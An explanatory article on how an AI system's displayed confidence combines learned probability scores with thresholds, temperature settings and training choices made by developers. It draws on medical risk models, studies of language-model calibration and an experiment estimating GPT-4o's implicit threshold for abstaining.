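# When an AI system's stated confidence reflects a threshold its developer chose

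## Scores, calibration and thresholds

An AI system's stated confidence is the certainty it presents to a user. It can be a percentage, a label such as "high risk" or "match", a phrase such as "I'm sure", or just the fact that an answer appeared. Hospitals, banks, police forces, intelligence agencies and chatbot users act on such outputs. Part of that certainty is an estimate that a model learned from past cases. The rest comes from the developer, who builds the system, or the deployer, such as the hospital or bank that uses it. One of them decides how high the estimate must be before an alarm sounds and which words then appear on the screen.

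Users normally see only the final label, so the estimate and the decision are easy to confuse. Suppose a nurse reads that a patient is at "high risk" of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An estimated chance of 6% or 60% could produce that label, depending on where somebody set the threshold.

### Score, rule and label

A confident output has three layers. The first is the score, the number the model produces for a case, such as a probability, a risk score from 0 to 100, or a measure of how similar two faces are. The second is a rule that turns the score into an action. This rule is usually a threshold, the score at which the system changes what it does, for instance from silence to an alarm or from "I don't know" to an answer. The third is the words, colours or figures that reach the user.

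Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Gemini language models, shows a score, a level and a blocking threshold in one example. A sample program instructs the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. A filter checks the reply for harassment and gives it a probability score of 0.716. Google sorts such scores into four levels (negligible, low, medium, high), and this one counts as "medium". The program is set to block anything rated low or above, so the user doesn't receive the reply. If the programmer had chosen to block only "high", the same reply with the same score would have gone through. The outcome therefore depends on both Google's cutoff for "medium" and the programmer's choice of which levels to block.

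Sometimes nobody deploying a system chooses its threshold. scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, has one command that returns probabilities and another that returns labels, and the labelling command applies a fixed cut-off of 0.5. A programmer who asks only for labels adopts that cut-off, perhaps without noticing. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* separates the statistical problem of predicting probabilities from the decision problem of acting on them, and describes the library's fixed cut-off as "most certainly not ideal for most use cases".

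A system can also have several thresholds. The Alan Turing Institute's *Confidence Thresholding* describes systems in which predictions above 95% confidence go through automatically, those between 70% and 95% trigger a further check, and anything lower gets close human oversight. In its examples, the threshold for going through automatically is 98% for a self-driving car changing lanes and 90% for a payment passing a fraud check.

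*Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of Google PAIR's design guidance, notes that designers who show confidence as High, Medium or Low must also set the cut-offs between those labels. A percentage avoids these cut-offs, but a newcomer may not know whether 80% is high or low for the task.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score can be good in two ways that have surprisingly little to do with each other.

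Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. Of all the cases to which a calibrated model gives 80%, about 80% turn out true. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, give the formal version:

E[y | p(x) = v] = v

Here x is the model's input, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, p(x) is the model's prediction, and v is any value the prediction takes. Across all cases where the model predicts v, the average of y should be v.

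Calibration only guarantees accuracy on average over groups of cases. One calibrated forecaster can put tomorrow's chance of rain at 60% while another puts it at 30%. Gopalan and Hu explain that these forecasts don't contradict each other, because each number is an average over a different set of days. A model can also be calibrated across a whole population without being calibrated for everyone in it. A disease model may be right on average but wrong for patients with a certain medical history, if there are too few of them to change the overall figure much.

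A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated while knowing almost nothing, by giving the long-run average chance of rain every day. Weather researchers call this the climatological forecast. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe it as useless for guiding decisions.

Such a forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to rank true cases above false ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that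 estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though a woman at extreme risk would then look safe.

The British models NICE Framingham and QRISK2-2011 both predict a person's ten-year risk of heart disease, and researchers tested them on two million UK patients. They ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.776 and 0.771, but Framingham overestimated risk while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and Framingham would select 206, according to Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*. The extra 96 men would count as high-risk because Framingham's estimates are too high, an error that a ranking measure such as AUROC cannot detect.

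### One model at two thresholds

In an invented example, a calibrated model scores 1,000 cases. It gives 100 of them a probability of 0.8, 200 a probability of 0.4, and 700 a probability of 0.05. Because the model is calibrated, 80 cases in the first group are true, 80 in the second, and 35 in the third, for a total of 195. The AUROC is about 0.85, which is respectable.

Someone has to decide which cases get the label "high risk". Two measures describe the result. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true cases.

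| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged "high risk" | 100 | 300 |
| True cases among them | 80 | 160 |
| False alarms | 20 | 140 |
| True cases missed | 115 | 35 |
| PPV | 80% | 53% |
| Sensitivity | 41% | 82% |

Both columns describe the same model and differ only in the threshold for "high risk". Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches twice as many of the true cases, but the label is then right only a little more than half the time, down from four times in five. Someone who had learned to trust the label at the higher threshold would now trust it too much, and nothing on the screen would show that the threshold had changed. The lower threshold also gives the same label to a case scored 0.4 and a case scored 0.8.

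In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) tested the ADNEX risk model at a range of thresholds. Raising the threshold from 6% to 50% lowered its sensitivity from 98% to 76% and raised its PPV from 64% to 85%. They conclude that "there is no such thing as 'the' sensitivity of a risk model", and criticise researchers for quite often reporting a sensitivity without the threshold that produced it.

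A risk label can give a misleading impression of the odds. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts death in hospital among neurocritical-care patients. In the external test, nearly 70% of the patients classed as high-risk survived to discharge. This need not be a fault in the model, since a 30% chance of dying may well be high compared with other patients on the ward. But a family hearing "high risk of death" would probably not guess that the patient was more likely to survive. The paper warns against premature pessimism and rules out using the threshold as a trigger for limiting treatment.

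PPV also depends on how common true cases are, which neither the model nor the threshold controls. Suppose the invented model is used where only 20 cases in 1,000 are true, and true and false cases each get the same spread of scores as before. At a threshold of 0.2, the sensitivity is still 82%, so the system catches about 16 of the 20 true cases. But it flags about 170 of the 980 false cases too, so the PPV drops from 53% to roughly 9%. The scores are no longer calibrated either, because only about a quarter of the cases that score 0.8 are now true. This is a practical danger because developers often train medical models on samples in which the disease is more common than it will be in use, as Flores and colleagues note.

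### The cost rule

The table alone doesn't show whether 0.5 or 0.2 is the better threshold, because one gives fewer false alarms and the other gives fewer misses. To choose between them, somebody has to decide how bad each kind of error is.

Take a single case in which the event has probability p. Write C_FP for the cost of a false alarm (a "false positive") and C_FN for the cost of a miss (a "false negative"), and let correct decisions cost nothing. Acting goes wrong only if the event is absent, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding back goes wrong only if the event is real, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is therefore the cheaper option when

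p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, and so the rule is to act when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad, it is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is about 1%, and nearly all the alarms near it will be false. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) contains the same short proof, with the corollary that a threshold of 0.5 is suboptimal whenever one error is worse than the other.

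Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace the rule's first formal medical versions to Pauker and Kassirer in 1975 and 1980, and find the same structure in bail decisions, police searches, lending and fraud detection. Gopalan and Hu use the example of an umbrella to show what calibration is good for. If getting wet is a loss of 0.9 and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1, it is best to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. This threshold is right for someone who knows the true probability of rain each day, and also for someone who has only a calibrated forecast, however crude.

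The formula can also be used to work out, from a threshold, how many errors of one kind are accepted to avoid one of the other. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% with ADNEX when they choose between advanced and conservative surgery. According to Van Calster and colleagues, that means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. This ratio applies to patients whose estimated risk is right at the threshold. Across all the patients flagged, the proportion with benign tumours is usually much lower. In their data, the 10% threshold flagged 578 of 894 women, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 a benign one.

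In practice correct decisions have costs too, since treatment can harm a patient who needs it. Wynants and colleagues give the fuller formula, which adds C_TP for a true case that the system flags and C_TN for a false case that it leaves alone:

threshold = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP + C_FN − C_TP − C_TN)

For ADNEX, the loss was set at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer found and treated, 5 for needless surgery and 0 for a correct all-clear. Catching a cancer therefore avoids a loss of 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

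### Why the data cannot supply the costs

The 95 and the 5 in that example are estimated percentages of patients who die or suffer severe harm, so evidence has something to say about costs. A hospital can count the complications that follow unnecessary operations. But counting leaves open how a complication should weigh against a cancer found late, and the example has already answered a question of that sort by adding deaths and severe complications together as though they were the same thing. (Whether such weighing is at bottom a value judgement matters a good deal for who should answer for the result.)

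The training data alone cannot determine the threshold. They contain each patient's age, blood markers and scan results, and whether the tumour proved malignant. A model can learn the probability of malignancy from these records, but not how much a needless operation matters, because nothing in them depends on that. Two hospitals could hold identical records and have good reason to use different thresholds. At a hospital with a long waiting list for specialists, for instance, each false alarm does more harm because it delays care for someone who needs it.

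People who use the same forecast disagree about costs. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) treats this as normal, since each decision maker has their own costs and preferences. Van Calster and colleagues report that the thresholds clinicians from several countries considered reasonable for ADNEX ranged from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts up to 19 needless operations to treat one cancer; at 40%, up to three to treat two. Some of these doctors would therefore consider a woman with a predicted risk of 20% high-risk and others would consider her low-risk, even if they all agreed on the 20%. Official bodies also differ. In 2013 American heart associations lowered the usual risk thresholds for preventive treatment, and a later guideline from the US Preventive Services Task Force raised the threshold again. For preventive drugs against breast cancer, one American guideline set the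 threshold at a five-year risk of 1.66%.

A probability alone also doesn't show how severe the event would be. Google's *Safety settings*, which covers another route to the Gemini models, explains that the filters there block text based on its probability of being unsafe, not its severity. For example, a filter may give "The robot punched me" a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up," even though a reader may find the second sentence worse.

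Software can compute an "optimal" threshold from the data alone, but only by building in an assumption about how bad each kind of error is. Choosing the threshold with the fewest errors means treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which Wynants and colleagues consider rarely appropriate in medicine. Another popular method, the Youden index, maximises sensitivity plus specificity (the share of false cases that the system correctly leaves alone). It gives the two equal weight, which implies a threshold equal to the share of true cases in the population. In the invented example that would be 19.5%, however bad each kind of error is. scikit-learn lets users supply their own measure. In its example, using an insurance company's measure moves the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.02 without changing any of the probabilities.

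### Good scores with bad thresholds, and the reverse

On the thousand cases, a threshold of 0.5 produces 20 false alarms and 115 misses, while a threshold of 0.2 produces 140 false alarms and 35 misses. If a miss does four units of harm and a false alarm does one, the total is 20 + 460 = 480 units at 0.5 and 140 + 140 = 280 at 0.2. The scores are perfectly calibrated either way, so no calibration test would detect the extra 200 units of harm at the higher threshold. If both errors do one unit of harm, 0.5 is the better threshold, with a total of 135 units compared with 175.

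*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* argues that thresholds can be badly placed simply because people prefer numbers that are easy to remember. Two standard risk calculators for intensive care set a threshold of 3.5 mg/dL for creatinine, a marker of kidney function. When a round number misses the best threshold, patients whose values fall between the two carry a risk that treatment could have reduced.

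A well-chosen threshold cannot make up for scores that fail to separate true cases from the rest. If the invented model were replaced by one that gave all 1,000 cases the same score, 0.195, the new model would still be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5. With the same four-to-one costs and the correct threshold of 0.2, it would flag nobody and miss all 195 true cases, at a cost of 780, compared with 280 for the original model. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would flag everybody, at a cost of 805. No threshold would flag only some of the cases, because they all have the same score. Recalibration would not help either. The standard methods stretch or shift the scores without changing their order, so they leave discrimination unchanged, as Van Calster and colleagues point out after recalibrating ADNEX.

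The cost rule also relies on accurate probabilities. In the ADNEX data just mentioned, they were somewhat low: 23% more women had cancer than the model predicted. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the rule gives a threshold of 10%, but a threshold of 6% produced the lowest weighted total of errors on those data. Dominitz and Manski show more generally that the ideal threshold for a correct model can be a poor one for a flawed model, so they treat the choice of model and threshold as one decision.

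Overconfidence does the same kind of damage. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* gives an example in which a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/3, and a group of patients whose true probability of disease is 0.40 should be flagged. An overconfident model, which pushes every probability towards 0 or 1, gives that group a probability of 0.229 and so doesn't flag it, even though the threshold is correct. In a language model, the temperature setting can shift probabilities in much the same way.

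## How temperature and training change how sure a model sounds

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, which can be any number. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the raw score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Taking exponentials makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Software then draws the next token at random with those probabilities. The raw scores come from training, while someone can change T afterwards.

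If the raw scores of two options differ by 4, the higher-scoring option has a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−4/T)), where T is the temperature. That is 98% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 2 and 73% at 4.1. Temperature never changes which option ranks first, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number keeps them in order. A very high temperature brings both options close to 50%, and a temperature near 0 brings the higher-scoring option close to 100%. At exactly 0, the software takes the top token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

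### Sampling temperature and temperature scaling

Developers use T for two purposes. Sampling temperature controls how varied the text is. Temperature scaling corrects the model's probabilities. To do this, an engineer collects questions with known answers and fits the value of T that brings the probabilities closest to how often the model was right. The names are easy to confuse. For example, *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), which tests models at four sampling temperatures, describes that setting under the heading "Temperature Scaling".

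Suppose that on a set of test questions a model's favourite answer always leads by 4 but is right only 73% of the time. At T = 1 the model's stated confidence is 98%, which is far too high. Temperature scaling with T = 4.1 lowers it to 73%. The answers and their accuracy stay the same, but anyone who sees the percentage now sees one that matches the accuracy. Raising the sampling temperature to 4.1 instead would be a mistake, because the software would pick the less likely answer 27% of the time and the user would see no percentage.

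Real test sets contain leads of many sizes, so a single fitted constant corrects them only on average, but it still helps. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) reports that such a constant reduced the calibration error of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of that period, on data similar to that used to fit the models.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. A score of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin. Fitting the temperature T normally requires questions with known answers, but *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that instead uses the probabilities of a second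 model, which has been through only the first stage of training. Using Google's Gemma 3 12B as the second model reduced the calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0%.

### Why a repeated answer can pass for a certain one

Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 55% and another 45%, the probabilities are calibrated, and one of the two answers is right. At temperature 1, a user who asks twice gets the same answer only about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5%), which reflects the model's uncertainty. At a temperature of 0.05, the model gives the more likely answer 98% of the time, and at 0 it gives that answer every time. That answer is right 55% of the time, compared with 50.5% for answers sampled at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 therefore roughly doubles the agreement between replies but raises accuracy by less than five points, so a user who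 takes agreement as a sign of certainty will be badly misled.

Experiments on real models mostly find that moderate temperatures have little effect on output quality. *EVALOOOP* (2025) scores models by how many rounds of a repeated programming task they can sustain, and the average across 13 models was 6.38 with greedy decoding and 6.37 with random sampling. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), where models write code for three-dimensional objects, changing the temperature between 0, 0.7 and 1 made no distinguishable difference to the results of Gemini 3 Flash or Pro. A temperature of 2 gave the worst results throughout.

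In some tasks, however, a lower temperature can make a model more accurate. In *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 had to write out tree-structured expressions and then recover them. Its accuracy fell from 35.7% at temperature 0 to 30.7% at 0.4 and 13.9% at 1, and fell most for the most deeply nested expressions. One plausible reason is that a long, exact output gives random sampling many chances to pick a bad token. A low temperature can prevent errors that sampling causes, but it can't help when the model's most likely token is wrong.

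*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls that last case a "self-consistent" error, defined as one where the greedy answer and 15 random samples all mean the same thing and are all wrong. Consistency may even be a bad sign when choosing between models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models apply a medical concept across related questions, which is a different matter from temperature. Among models with equal benchmark knowledge, the more consistent ones were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept didn't predict where those mistakes would occur.

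*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes that replies can differ even at temperature 0, because of tiny rounding differences in the graphics chips. Users often can't choose the temperature. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, ran repeat tests on nine models that offer no temperature control, so only the developer can set it.

### Calibration before and after post-training

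Temperature adjusts the raw scores a model has already produced. A developer can also change which scores the model produces by training it further. The first stage, pre-training, produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example replies (instruction tuning) and using reinforcement learning, which rewards some replies over others, often according to human preferences.

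OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated but became less so after post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. In pre-training, the less probability a model gave to the text that actually came next, the larger its penalty. If a model gives 70% to answers that are right 60% of the time, it could lower its penalty just by shifting some probability away from them. The paper proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. The explanation also assumes, reasonably, that real training finds and makes the easy adjustments. Many kinds of post-training use a different objective, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

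Nakkiran and colleagues measured a model's confidence by drawing 50 replies to each question at temperature 1, grouping them by meaning, and taking the share of replies in the largest group. At a lower temperature, the replies would agree more often and the same model would look surer. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters, while many post-trained models were overconfident. The base version of Mistral 7B and a version fine-tuned on example replies were both fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further on preferences between replies was not.

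*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six newer base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The study measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
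|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

All six models became more accurate but worse calibrated. Training caused most of the loss of calibration, and the chat format added to it. When the researchers placed an answer in the model's own turn of the conversation, the model's stated confidence in it was on average 18 percentage points higher than when they placed the same answer in the user's turn. For GPT-5.2 the difference was 11 points. The models' ratings of four mutually exclusive options, which should total 100%, added up to about 200% or more when the options appeared as the model's own answers. A developer who displays a chatbot's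 confidence in its own reply has therefore chosen a format that inflates that confidence.

### Evidence from newer commercial models

Outsiders usually can't make the same before-and-after comparison for the leading commercial models, because the companies don't release the base versions. Researchers can only ask the finished model to state its confidence as a number. That number is different from the token probabilities in the GPT-4 result, and even base models are often bad at giving it. The newer studies therefore show how well the finished model does, but not how much post-training contributed.

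Finished models are still overconfident on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. As with people, the overconfidence was concentrated in hard tasks, and most models were underconfident on easy ones.

In the LifeEval test, a model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and gives the probability that the guess falls within a certain number of years. Official life tables supply the true probability. Models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average calibration error of 0.04. Ordinary chat models had an average error of 0.15, with almost the same accuracy. The chat model Claude Haiku 3 had an average stated confidence of 80%, but the average true probability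 was 53%.

The best models now do about as well as a careful person on a test of stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-choice questions, including some that only someone who was there could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and the score reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, while a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models, had the worst score, 0.367.

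A good result on one test doesn't always carry over to another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) quizzed several models on reading charts and tables. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tied for best on ConfidenceBench, averaged 98% confidence on this quiz but was right 84% of the time. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Fable 5 were both right 97% of the time, but GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was 98% and Claude Fable 5's was 89%. A user judging by confidence alone would have trusted GPT-5.6-sol more, even though the two were equally accurate.

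More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after solving each problem. On logic questions, the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.34 before the solution to 0.47 after it, and its ratings became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3 was the second-best performer but had more than twice the calibration error of GPT-5.2. The paper concludes that size and reasoning skill alone don't produce good calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem to what developers measure, arguing that training improves the accuracy that benchmarks report, while hardly anyone reports calibration.

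### Hedging words, ratings and "I don't know"

A model can express doubt with a word such as "might", with a low confidence rating, or by declining to answer. If all three drew on the same internal estimate, the choice between them would only be stylistic. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) tested whether they do, using one small model, Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode switched off.

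The experiment used 450 short logic stories, 150 with a certain answer and 300 with an uncertain one. In a typical story, an object is in one of three boxes. Its location is certain if the story rules out two boxes and uncertain if it rules out only one. The model had to complete a sentence about the object, answer with "I don't know" as an option, or rate its confidence from 1 to 5. A second model, Claude Haiku, judged whether the completed sentences expressed certainty. Only a rating of 5 counted as certain.

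Qwen3-4B was rightly certain when the story settled the question. When the story left the question open, the model still expressed certainty in 14% of cases in the sentence format, 27% when "I don't know" was available, and 80% with ratings, even though a rating of 4 would have counted as doubt. The prompt may explain part of the 80%, because it asked for a rating without first asking for an answer, and a 5 could conceivably mean certainty that the question has no definite answer.

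The researchers then used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity into features, many of them recognisable. They picked out the 20 features that were most active in uncertain stories and pushed the output most strongly towards "might" or "could". Switching these off in stories the model had handled correctly cut its rate of properly expressed doubt from 99% to 0%. Switching off the top 20 certainty features had no effect. Mazzaccara and colleagues infer that certainty is the default in this model, spread over many shared features, and that doubt appears only when a small group of dedicated features overrides it.

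Amplifying the same 20 features corrected 32 of the 34 sentences that had been wrongly certain and turned 30 of 82 unjustified answers into "I don't know", but it corrected only one of 241 ratings. Wording and abstention therefore seem to share part of an internal source in this model. The evidence that ratings share it is much weaker. They drifted down a little, but the model had put 95% of its probability on "5" in those cases, too much for the features to overcome. The paper counts this as the features carrying over to all three formats, which is a generous reading of the ratings result.

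Ratings do carry information, though. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced how three other models produce them and found that the model forms an assessment while answering, stores it just after the answer, and retrieves it when asked for a rating. The stored assessment contained information about the answer's quality beyond the token probabilities. The miscalibration may arise when the model converts this assessment to a number. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two models of 3 billion parameters and found a small set of components that raises the confidence number. Adjusting these components reduced one model's calibration error from 0.49 to 0.11.

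Larger models also seem to do worse with percentages than with words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence both as a percentage and as one of seven labels from "very low" to "very high", and the percentages were worse calibrated in five of the six post-trained models. But they needed a number for each label to calculate this, and they spaced the seven evenly from 0 to 1. Different numbers would give the same labels a different calibration error. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead defines its labels in the prompt, where "Likely" means 60% to 70%.

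### When the developer chooses what the model learns

One objection to separating what a model learned from what people chose is that the developer picks the rewards from which the model learns its manner. If those rewards favour a confident tone, the resulting certainty is as much a design decision as any threshold. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier research which found that reward models, the programs that grade replies during training, often give higher scores to confident replies whether or not they are correct.

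Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, provide the most direct test. They trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two ways on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. One version got a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With this reward a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer costs no more than an admission of ignorance. The other version also had to state a confidence q, and lost the squared difference between q and the outcome. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

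p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model gets the highest average reward for an answer by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. The remaining term, p², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model has no reason to choose a bad answer just to state its confidence accurately.

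The two versions were almost equally accurate, at 63.0% with the plain reward and 62.1% with the confidence reward, but their calibration errors were 0.37 and 0.03, respectively. With the plain reward, the stated confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones (its AUROC was 0.50, against 0.69 with the confidence reward). The comparison is slightly uneven, because the plain-reward version wasn't trained to state its confidence and did so only in the test. The benefit was also smaller on six other sets of questions, where the calibration errors were 0.46 and 0.21. Still, the base model and the questions were the same, and the difference in stated confidence came from the researchers' choice of reward.

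So the objection is largely right about how sure a model sounds. A developer can't blame a chatbot's overconfidence on the training data alone when another reward could have produced a better-calibrated model that was almost as accurate. The developer may well have made this choice unwittingly, since a developer who rewards only correct answers is probably thinking about accuracy.

Estimates and thresholds are still different kinds of thing. The confidence reward favored agreement with the facts without specifying a confidence level for any particular question, so the model had to learn from the examples which questions deserved 60%. A hospital or bank can move a threshold without retraining anything and compare the old and new settings on the same cases. Changing a reward means training the model again, which normally only the developer can do. Others who can see the probabilities can use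 temperature scaling to repair some of the damage to calibration, but it can't restore a distinction between right and wrong answers that the scores no longer contain.

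## An experiment that separates confidence from the threshold for answering

A hospital can look up the threshold of its sepsis alarm. A language model that answers some questions and says "I don't know" to others also behaves as if it had a threshold, but possibly nobody chose it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by a Google DeepMind team led by Dharshan Kumaran, describes an experiment that estimates this threshold and then tries to change the confidence and the threshold separately. Most of the results concern OpenAI's GPT-4o. The part that alters a model's internal activity uses Google's Gemma 3 27B, because outsiders can download and modify it.

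### The same questions with and without a way out

The researchers took 1,000 hard factual questions from a test called SimpleQA and gave each one four options. One was right, and another language model wrote the other three: a close wrong answer, a more distant one, and one unrelated to the question. For example, when the question was who received an engineering award in 2010, the options were three people's names and "Golden Gate".

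In the first phase, the model had to pick one of the four options, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its chosen option and corrected it by temperature scaling, using a separate set of 1,000 questions. In this experiment, "confidence" means that corrected probability. GPT-4o's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.75. The model could not abstain in this phase, so a decision to abstain can't have influenced the measurement.

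In the second phase, the model received the same questions with a fifth option for not answering. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one among its options. It told the model to choose 5 if it saw no clearly correct answer, and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and abstained on the other 56.6%.

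The model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. Out of 1,000 questions, it gave 229 fewer wrong answers than before, but also 337 fewer right ones. If abstaining does neither good nor harm, this much caution is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does at least about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably the case for questions about drug doses but not for trivia questions in a pub quiz.

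### Recovering a threshold that nobody wrote down

To find the threshold, the researchers fitted a logistic model, a standard way of relating a yes-or-no outcome to one or more numbers:

Pr(abstain) = σ(b₀ + b_C × confidence + b_D × difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Difficulty is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right, with the options in different orders, so a high value means an easy question. Fitting the equation means finding the values of b₀, b_C and b_D that best match the 1,000 decisions. The fitted b_C is negative because the model abstains less when it is more confident.

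Since σ(0) is 0.5, the model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the sum inside the brackets is zero. Solving for confidence gives the implicit threshold:

threshold = −(b₀ + b_D × difficulty) / b_C

The researchers estimated GPT-4o's threshold for answering a question of average difficulty at about 77%. Under the cost rule for thresholds, that amounts to treating a wrong answer as a little over three times as bad as withholding a right one.

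GPT-4o switches gradually from abstaining to answering around 77% confidence. The researchers measure how gradual the switch is with the policy temperature, 1/|b_C|, which is unrelated to sampling temperature. With a policy temperature near zero, a model would always answer above the threshold and never below it. GPT-4o's was about 19 percentage points. With the fitted values, it abstains about a third of the time when 90% confident and answers nearly 30% of the time when 60% confident.

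The 77% threshold is uncertain. It matches the coefficients of a larger model that also includes how easily relevant text can be found on Wikipedia and ten measures of the question's topic. The published coefficients for confidence alone (2.746 and −4.871) give a threshold of 56%. The gap of about 20 points is surprising because the extra predictors improved the fit only slightly.

The number also depends on the temperature scaling. GPT-4o's raw probabilities were far too high, so the researchers divided its raw scores by 4.1. In a choice between two options, a corrected confidence of 77% would correspond to a raw probability of 99.3%. Applying a 77% threshold to the raw probabilities would therefore make the system answer much more often.

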